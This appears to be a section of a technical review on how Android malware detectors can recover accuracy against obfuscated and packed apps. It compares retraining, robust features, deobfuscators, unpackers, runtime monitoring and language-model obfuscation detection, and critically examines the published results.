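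## How can detection of obfuscated and packed apps be restored?

Ordinary obfuscation changes an app's features but leaves most of its code readable. A detector can recover by learning the changed features, relying on other features or reversing the change. Full packing hides the original code, which leaves little for most of these methods to analyze. For packed apps, the main options are to recover the code or observe the app while it runs.

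### Training on obfuscated apps

The simplest remedy is to add obfuscated copies of the training apps to the training set. Each copy can keep its original's label, which avoids the errors that come from labeling obfuscated apps with VirusTotal's engines.

*DexRay* (2021) tested this on Drebin and on the DexRay detector, which turns an app's DEX code into a one-row image and classifies it with a neural network. The table gives detection rates on malware whose original versions were not in the training set.

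| Training set | DexRay, original malware | DexRay, obfuscated malware | Drebin, original malware | Drebin, obfuscated malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original apps only | 95% | 13% | 94% | 90% |
| With obfuscated copies of 25% of the apps | 94% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| With obfuscated copies of all the apps | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Adding obfuscated copies of a quarter of the training apps was enough to restore nearly all the detection DexRay had lost. Drebin, which also uses the manifest, had lost much less.

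The published scores imply that DexRay's false positive rate on obfuscated apps fell from about 4% to 2%, so the gain did not come from flagging every obfuscated app as malware. Bacci and co-workers reported a similar gain, but it is less certain because they obfuscated only the malware in their training set.

It is less clear whether the gain carries over to tools the detector has not seen. *DexRay* took its training and test copies from the same obfuscated collection. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested a Windows classifier on unfamiliar packers, it still detected malware well, but false alarms became very common for some packers. If Android detectors behave similarly, developers would have to keep adding training copies as new tools and versions appear.

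Obfuscators also fail on many apps, so the copies over-represent apps that are easy to take apart and rebuild.

### Features that survive obfuscation

A detector can also rely on features that obfuscation leaves intact, but designers disagree about whether to keep the features that it disrupts as well. *DroidSieve* (Suarez-Tangil, Dash and colleagues, 2017) argues for keeping both, because API calls still help detect unobfuscated malware. Traces of obfuscation, such as calls to reflection functions, can be evidence too.

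The DroidSieve detector adds features from parts of the APK that code obfuscators rarely change. It checks whether each file's extension matches its contents and looks for a second APK hidden among the app's assets. If it finds one, it extracts that APK's features too. It also compares component names with the app's package name, because a mismatch can mean that someone inserted code into an existing app.

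Suarez-Tangil and colleagues tested DroidSieve on 1,260 Malgenome samples and on obfuscated copies made by Maiorca and colleagues. Obfuscation reduced the share of samples with visible calls to Android's text-messaging functions from 21% to zero. But the share containing an APK disguised as another type of file stayed at 24%, compared with about 1% in a collection of benign apps.

After training on the original malware and 8,041 benign apps, DroidSieve detected 92.4% of the obfuscated copies, while a classifier with Drebin's features detected none. However, the test malware was all altered copies of training samples, and the test included no benign apps, so it did not measure false alarms. The result for Drebin's features also conflicts with the 90% in *DexRay*. The small malware collection and the use of a random forest instead of Drebin's usual support vector machine may partly explain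 the difference.

When the training set contained obfuscated malware, DroidSieve detected 99% of other obfuscated samples and wrongly flagged none of the held-out benign apps. However, its most important feature was now whether an app had been signed within about a day of its certificate's creation. That feature's importance score rose from 0.012 with the original malware to 0.181 with the obfuscated copies. Obfuscating the malware had required signing it again, while the benign apps kept their old signatures. The detector had therefore learned a shortcut that could raise false alarms on a new developer's first app.

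Some of DroidSieve's other features may also be tied to old malware. In a later collection of 10,581 malicious apps, only 2.2% contained a disguised APK.

RevealDroid, the detector by Garcia and colleagues, instead leaves out most fragile features, such as component names, intent filters and text constants, which renaming or encryption can change. It also leaves out permissions, which survive obfuscation, because its designers thought they added little accuracy. This choice is questionable, since permissions ranked among DroidSieve's most useful features for both original and obfuscated malware.

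RevealDroid counts calls to Android API methods and tries to recover those hidden by reflection. It starts at the instruction that invokes a method reflectively and works backwards through the code to find where the app obtained the method's name, then does the same for the class name. RevealDroid can recover a reflective call to `sendTextMessage` if the app stores both names as readable text, but it records an unresolved call if the names are encrypted.

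RevealDroid disassembles each native library and counts its calls to functions outside the library. It finds these libraries by checking the contents of every file in the APK, so giving a library an image file extension does not hide it.

Automatic feature selection reduced RevealDroid's candidate features from more than a million to 1,054. Of these, 595 describe API use, 454 describe native calls and five describe reflection. The reflection features are totals, one of which is the number of reflective calls that RevealDroid could not resolve, so this detector also uses a sign of obfuscation as evidence. Unresolved calls may be common in malware, since Dong and colleagues could seldom identify the targets of its reflective calls.

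Garcia and colleagues compared RevealDroid with three other detectors: MUDFLOW, which follows sensitive data through an app; Adagio, which uses call graphs; and a classifier that uses three of Drebin's feature groups (network addresses, requested permissions and used permissions). They obfuscated 1,188 malware samples with DroidChameleon, applying up to four techniques to each.

| Detector | Detection rate, original malware | Detection rate, obfuscated malware | False positive rate, first test | False positive rate, second test |
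|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevealDroid | 98% | 95% | 12% | 28% |
| MUDFLOW | 99% | 99% | 66% | 53% |
| Adagio | 98% | 54% | 24% | 27% |
| Three Drebin feature groups | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RevealDroid kept its detection rate but flagged more than a quarter of the benign apps in the second test. Obfuscation cannot have directly caused these false positives, because the benign apps were not obfuscated. The training set for that test was 90% malware, up from 82% in the first, which may have made RevealDroid more likely to flag an app. The 0% result for Drebin's features came from a classifier that lacked Drebin's component names, intent filters and API calls, so it does not describe the full detector.

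Some of the obfuscated malware may not have worked. Garcia and colleagues checked several samples by hand and found them usable, but the string encryption in the tool that had obfuscated them broke every app in the 2018 study by Hammad and colleagues.

A detector can lose little performance under obfuscation and still be the weaker choice. *Light up that Droid!* found this for RevealDroid when comparing it with Drebin.

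No published test seems to compare DroidSieve and RevealDroid on the same apps. The available evidence favours keeping permissions as features and recovering hidden calls where possible, as long as the training set includes obfuscated benign apps. Without those apps, the classifier is too likely to treat traces of obfuscation as a sign of malware.

The two detectors also differ in speed. DroidSieve took a median of 2.5 seconds per app on one processor core. RevealDroid took about 85 hours for 9,731 apps on a 64-core machine, or roughly 31 seconds per app.

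### Measuring which features are stable

Designers can also let an algorithm choose the features. Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DWFS-Obfuscation*, start with 747 features: 235 opcodes, 426 API calls and 86 permissions. They train a random forest on original malware and another on malware altered with each obfuscation technique. They then compare how important each feature is in the different models, and score it as

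S = (1 − βā)·I − βā·ΔI

Here, I is the feature's importance for original malware, and ΔI is its average change under obfuscation, with more weight on techniques that reduce accuracy more. The constant β sets how much stability matters, and ā is meant to raise the weight of stability when obfuscation does more damage.

As published, the formula does not do this. Wei and colleagues scale the damage from the different techniques to add up to 1 and then take the average. With seven techniques, ā is therefore always 1/7, whether obfuscation lowers accuracy slightly or severely.

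For example, if β is 1, a feature with an importance of 0.05 that changes by 0.04 under obfuscation scores 6/7 × 0.05 − 1/7 × 0.04, or about 0.037. A feature with an importance of 0.03 that does not change scores only about 0.026. The method would therefore rank the unstable feature higher unless the designer chose a larger β.

The selected features go into a graph neural network, which learns from the features of connected nodes. The graph covers only the code around sensitive API calls, which reduces storage by 83%. The best version identified the malware's family with 95.6% accuracy on original samples and 92.5% on obfuscated ones.

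These results are only indirect evidence about detection. All 8,664 samples were malicious and came from eight families, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The overall scores were identical to two decimal places for encryption, renaming, reflection and trivial changes. Wei and colleagues attribute this to stable features and independently drawn samples. But independent samples would normally give slightly different scores, so the four tests may have used the same data by mistake.

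### Reversing obfuscation before detection

If a tool could turn an obfuscated app back into something like the original, an existing detector could classify it without new features or training. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *An Empirical Study of Code Deobfuscations on Detecting Obfuscated Android Piggybacked Apps*. A piggybacked app is a copy of a legitimate app with malicious code added.

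The team started with 1,399 pairs of original and piggybacked apps and applied ten obfuscation methods to the piggybacked ones. They then tried two deobfuscators, Simplify and DeGuard. Simplify runs the code in a simulated Android virtual machine, works out what it does and rewrites it in a simpler form. DeGuard predicts meaningful names for renamed classes and methods, using a statistical model learned from unobfuscated apps.

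The detectors tested included Drebin and CSBD, which uses short blocks from an app's control-flow graph. Both were trained on the 1,399 original pairs. The table shows five of the ten methods.

| Obfuscation | Drebin, obfuscated | Drebin, after Simplify | Drebin, after DeGuard | CSBD, obfuscated | CSBD, after Simplify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk code | 33.3% | 63.3% | Not available | 13.0% | 33.0% |
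| Class renaming | 72.3% | 79.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% | 65.5% |
| Variable renaming | 75.6% | 76.3% | 68.6% | 81.5% | 69.4% |
| String encryption | 77.6% | 78.4% | 60.7% | 51.6% | 47.9% |
| Reflection | 82.8% | 77.9% | 52.9% | 37.6% | 43.4% |

Zhang and colleagues call these scores precision, but the altered test apps were all malicious, so the learned detectors' scores are probably detection rates. These scores do not measure how deobfuscation affects false alarms.

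Simplify helped most with junk code, where it nearly doubled Drebin's score. For most other obfuscation methods, it changed the score by less than a percentage point. The junk code result is surprising because the same paper includes a case in which Simplify failed to remove inserted junk code.

DeGuard lowered Drebin's score for all nine methods that it could process. DeGuard's website handled one app at a time, so the test covered only 50 apps per method. A detection rate from 50 apps can easily be off by 13 percentage points, but the drops for class renaming, reflection and string encryption are larger than that.

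A deobfuscator can make detection worse because it rarely restores the original code. DeGuard's predicted names may be easier for a person to understand, but Drebin matches exact names, so a sensible name that differs from the original still counts as a different feature. Both deobfuscators also introduce their own changes to the code. Training the detector on apps processed by the same deobfuscator might help, because their features would better match those of the apps being checked, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

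The experiment probably overstates how well all the detectors would work on new malware, since the test apps were altered versions of the training apps. It also lacks a control in which the apps were only rebuilt.

Language models may offer a more flexible way to restore names and explain code. Ferrari and colleagues plan to study this, but so far they have tested only whether the models recognise obfuscation.

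### Recovering code from packed apps

Deobfuscation requires readable code, so an unpacker must first recover the code of a fully packed app. One type of unpacker intercepts the Android functions that load the code, and another searches the app's memory for DEX files after the loader has restored them. A static detector could then combine the recovered code with the original manifest.

A scanner can restore detection by unpacking the app if the packer is simple. Unpacking probably explains why one antivirus product handled UPX so well in the Windows test by Fleshman and colleagues. A scanner could also undo the weak encoding in THost9.

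Current commercial packers are much harder to unpack. *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* describes a test of five unpackers. Youpk, whose makers say it supports the Chinese packer Ijiami, recovered no code from 86% of 120 apps packed with Ijiami, even with extra waiting time. Some of the code it did recover was incomplete or depended on native code. The other four tools were tested on a separate group of 20 packed apps. DexHunter failed on all of them, BlackDex often crashed, and the packers' defences stopped the other two.

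Much of this difficulty comes from packers that restore one method at a time or never restore the original bytecode. Even a partly successful unpacker may give a detector the code for an app's opening screen but not for a malicious function that first runs a week later.

Partially recovered code might be enough for a detector to identify malware, since a few features can determine its classification. *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* did not run a malware detector on the recovered code, so the failure rate of unpackers does not measure how much malware a detector would miss.

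### Analysing packed apps while they run

An analyst may be able to find out what a packed app does without unpacking it, by using a tool that records the app's calls to Android's functions as it runs. The app still has to call these functions to send a text message or read the phone's identity number.

*To Unpack or Not to Unpack* tested how often Frida, a widely used tool for monitoring running apps, could do this. The apps included 7,913 from a Chinese store, of which 58.8% were packed according to the paper's detailed results, though its introduction gives the figure as nearly half. Under Frida, 33.8% of the packed Chinese apps failed to start, compared with 15.5% of the unpacked ones.

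Roughly two thirds of the packed apps therefore started while being monitored, although existing unpackers could rarely recover their code. The comparison overstates Frida's success, because each test lasted only 15 seconds and some defences react later. It also shows that many apps resist monitoring without being packed.

The paper introduces Purifire, a tool for running Frida on more of the apps that had stopped or crashed. It works from the phone's operating system kernel, where apps have difficulty noticing it, and changes what their defensive checks find. Analysts have to write rules for each packer version. With the available rules, Purifire allowed Frida to run on 662 (28%) of 2,340 apps that had previously blocked it, and 448 of those 662 were packed.

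With the additional access, an existing research tool found 131,173 distinct items of identifying information across 1,214 apps, up from 79,260. In a separate test on 35 apps, recorded accesses to shared files rose from 267 to 7,565.

These apps came from ordinary stores, and the tests measured what researchers could observe, not whether they could tell malware from benign apps. Dynamic analysis is also still resource-intensive, malware can evade it, and someone has to keep Purifire's rules up to date.

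### Recognising protection without treating it as malice

Deeper analysis takes more time and computation, so a store may want to reserve it for apps that a static detector cannot judge reliably. A separate tool can first check each app for a packer, and the store can send packed apps to an unpacker or a sandbox without counting the packer as evidence of malice. This avoids the shortcut problem if the final verdict depends on what the deeper analysis finds.

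The extra work depends on the store. At the rates in Blazquez and Tapiador's survey, 10,000 apps from Google Play would include 59 packed ones, and the same number from Huawei's AppGallery would include 4,300. If each packed app took five minutes in a sandbox (an invented figure), one machine would need about five hours for the Google Play apps and 15 days for the AppGallery apps.

Recognising that an app uses a commercial packer is easier than identifying which one. *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* compared APKiD with NP-Manager, a tool that specialises in Chinese packers. Apps that APKiD labelled as using a modified UPX often turned out to use Ijiami. This error matters little if the store only needs to know that an app is packed, but it could lead an analyst to choose the wrong unpacker.

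Lighter obfuscation is harder to recognise with fixed rules. Ferrari and colleagues tested whether six general-purpose language models could recognise it. They gave the models a sample of each app's classes in a readable form of bytecode, asked five times whether each class was obfuscated, and used the majority answer. They counted an app as obfuscated if the share of its classes judged obfuscated exceeded a threshold.

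The benchmark consisted of ten open-source apps and 100 obfuscated versions of them. With a detailed prompt and a threshold of 10%, the best model, gpt-5-mini, classified every app correctly. But the team chose this combination from 162 that it tested on the same apps, so the perfect score probably overestimates its accuracy on other apps.

The model classified 72% of 1,000 Google Play apps from 2026 as obfuscated. Two researchers then inspected 88 of the apps by hand, 44 that the model had called obfuscated and 44 that it had not. They judged that 82% of the first group were obfuscated, and very few of the second. These rates suggest that about 60% of the 1,000 apps were obfuscated and that the model wrongly flagged about a third of the rest. The sample is small, but this is much worse than the model's result on the benchmark, where it raised no false alarms.

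The models recognised some techniques better than others. When asked to name the technique, gpt-5-mini was right for all apps with renamed classes or encrypted strings, 80% of those with call indirection and 33% of those with reflection. Reflection is also one of the techniques that can hide the most from a detector based on API calls. Ferrari and colleagues note that more advanced models might do better, at a higher cost.

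On the same benchmark, Niroshan and colleagues' classifier recognised 78% of the obfuscated apps but also flagged 90% of the clean ones. This is another reason to doubt the obfuscation rates they reported.

Recognising obfuscation in general is not selective enough to decide which apps need deeper analysis. It would send most Google Play apps to the sandbox, many of them only because R8 had renamed their classes, a change that a detector like Drebin can handle. The language model also took an average of 282 seconds per app, perhaps as long as a short sandbox run. The model would be more useful for identifying the obfuscation technique in apps that are hard for a detector to classify, so that an analyst could choose a suitable deobfuscator. The benchmark included neither malware nor packed apps, so this use still needs testing.

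### Which remedies work for packed apps?

The remedies differ in how much they help once the original code is hidden. The packing entries in the first three rows are predictions based on how packers work, because the studies above did not test those remedies on fully packed Android apps.

| Remedy | Lighter obfuscation | Full packing |
|---|---|---|
| Training on altered copies | Restores most detection when the tool is familiar | Can reduce false alarms on a known packer, but cannot reveal the hidden code |
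| Features that survive | Often keeps losses small | Leaves mainly the manifest, certificate and readable files |
| Deobfuscation | Helps with some techniques and harms detection with others | Has to wait until an unpacker recovers the code |
| Unpacking | Unnecessary | Works on simple packers, but often fails on current commercial ones |
| Analysis while the app runs | Can show behaviour that static features miss | Can show behaviour without recovering the code |
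| Recognition as a separate step | Selects too many apps if it includes renaming | Selects the apps that need unpacking or a sandbox |

Training on packed apps can still be worthwhile. If the training set contains both benign and malicious apps packed with the same packer, the detector is less likely to treat the loader as evidence of malice and can give more weight to the manifest.
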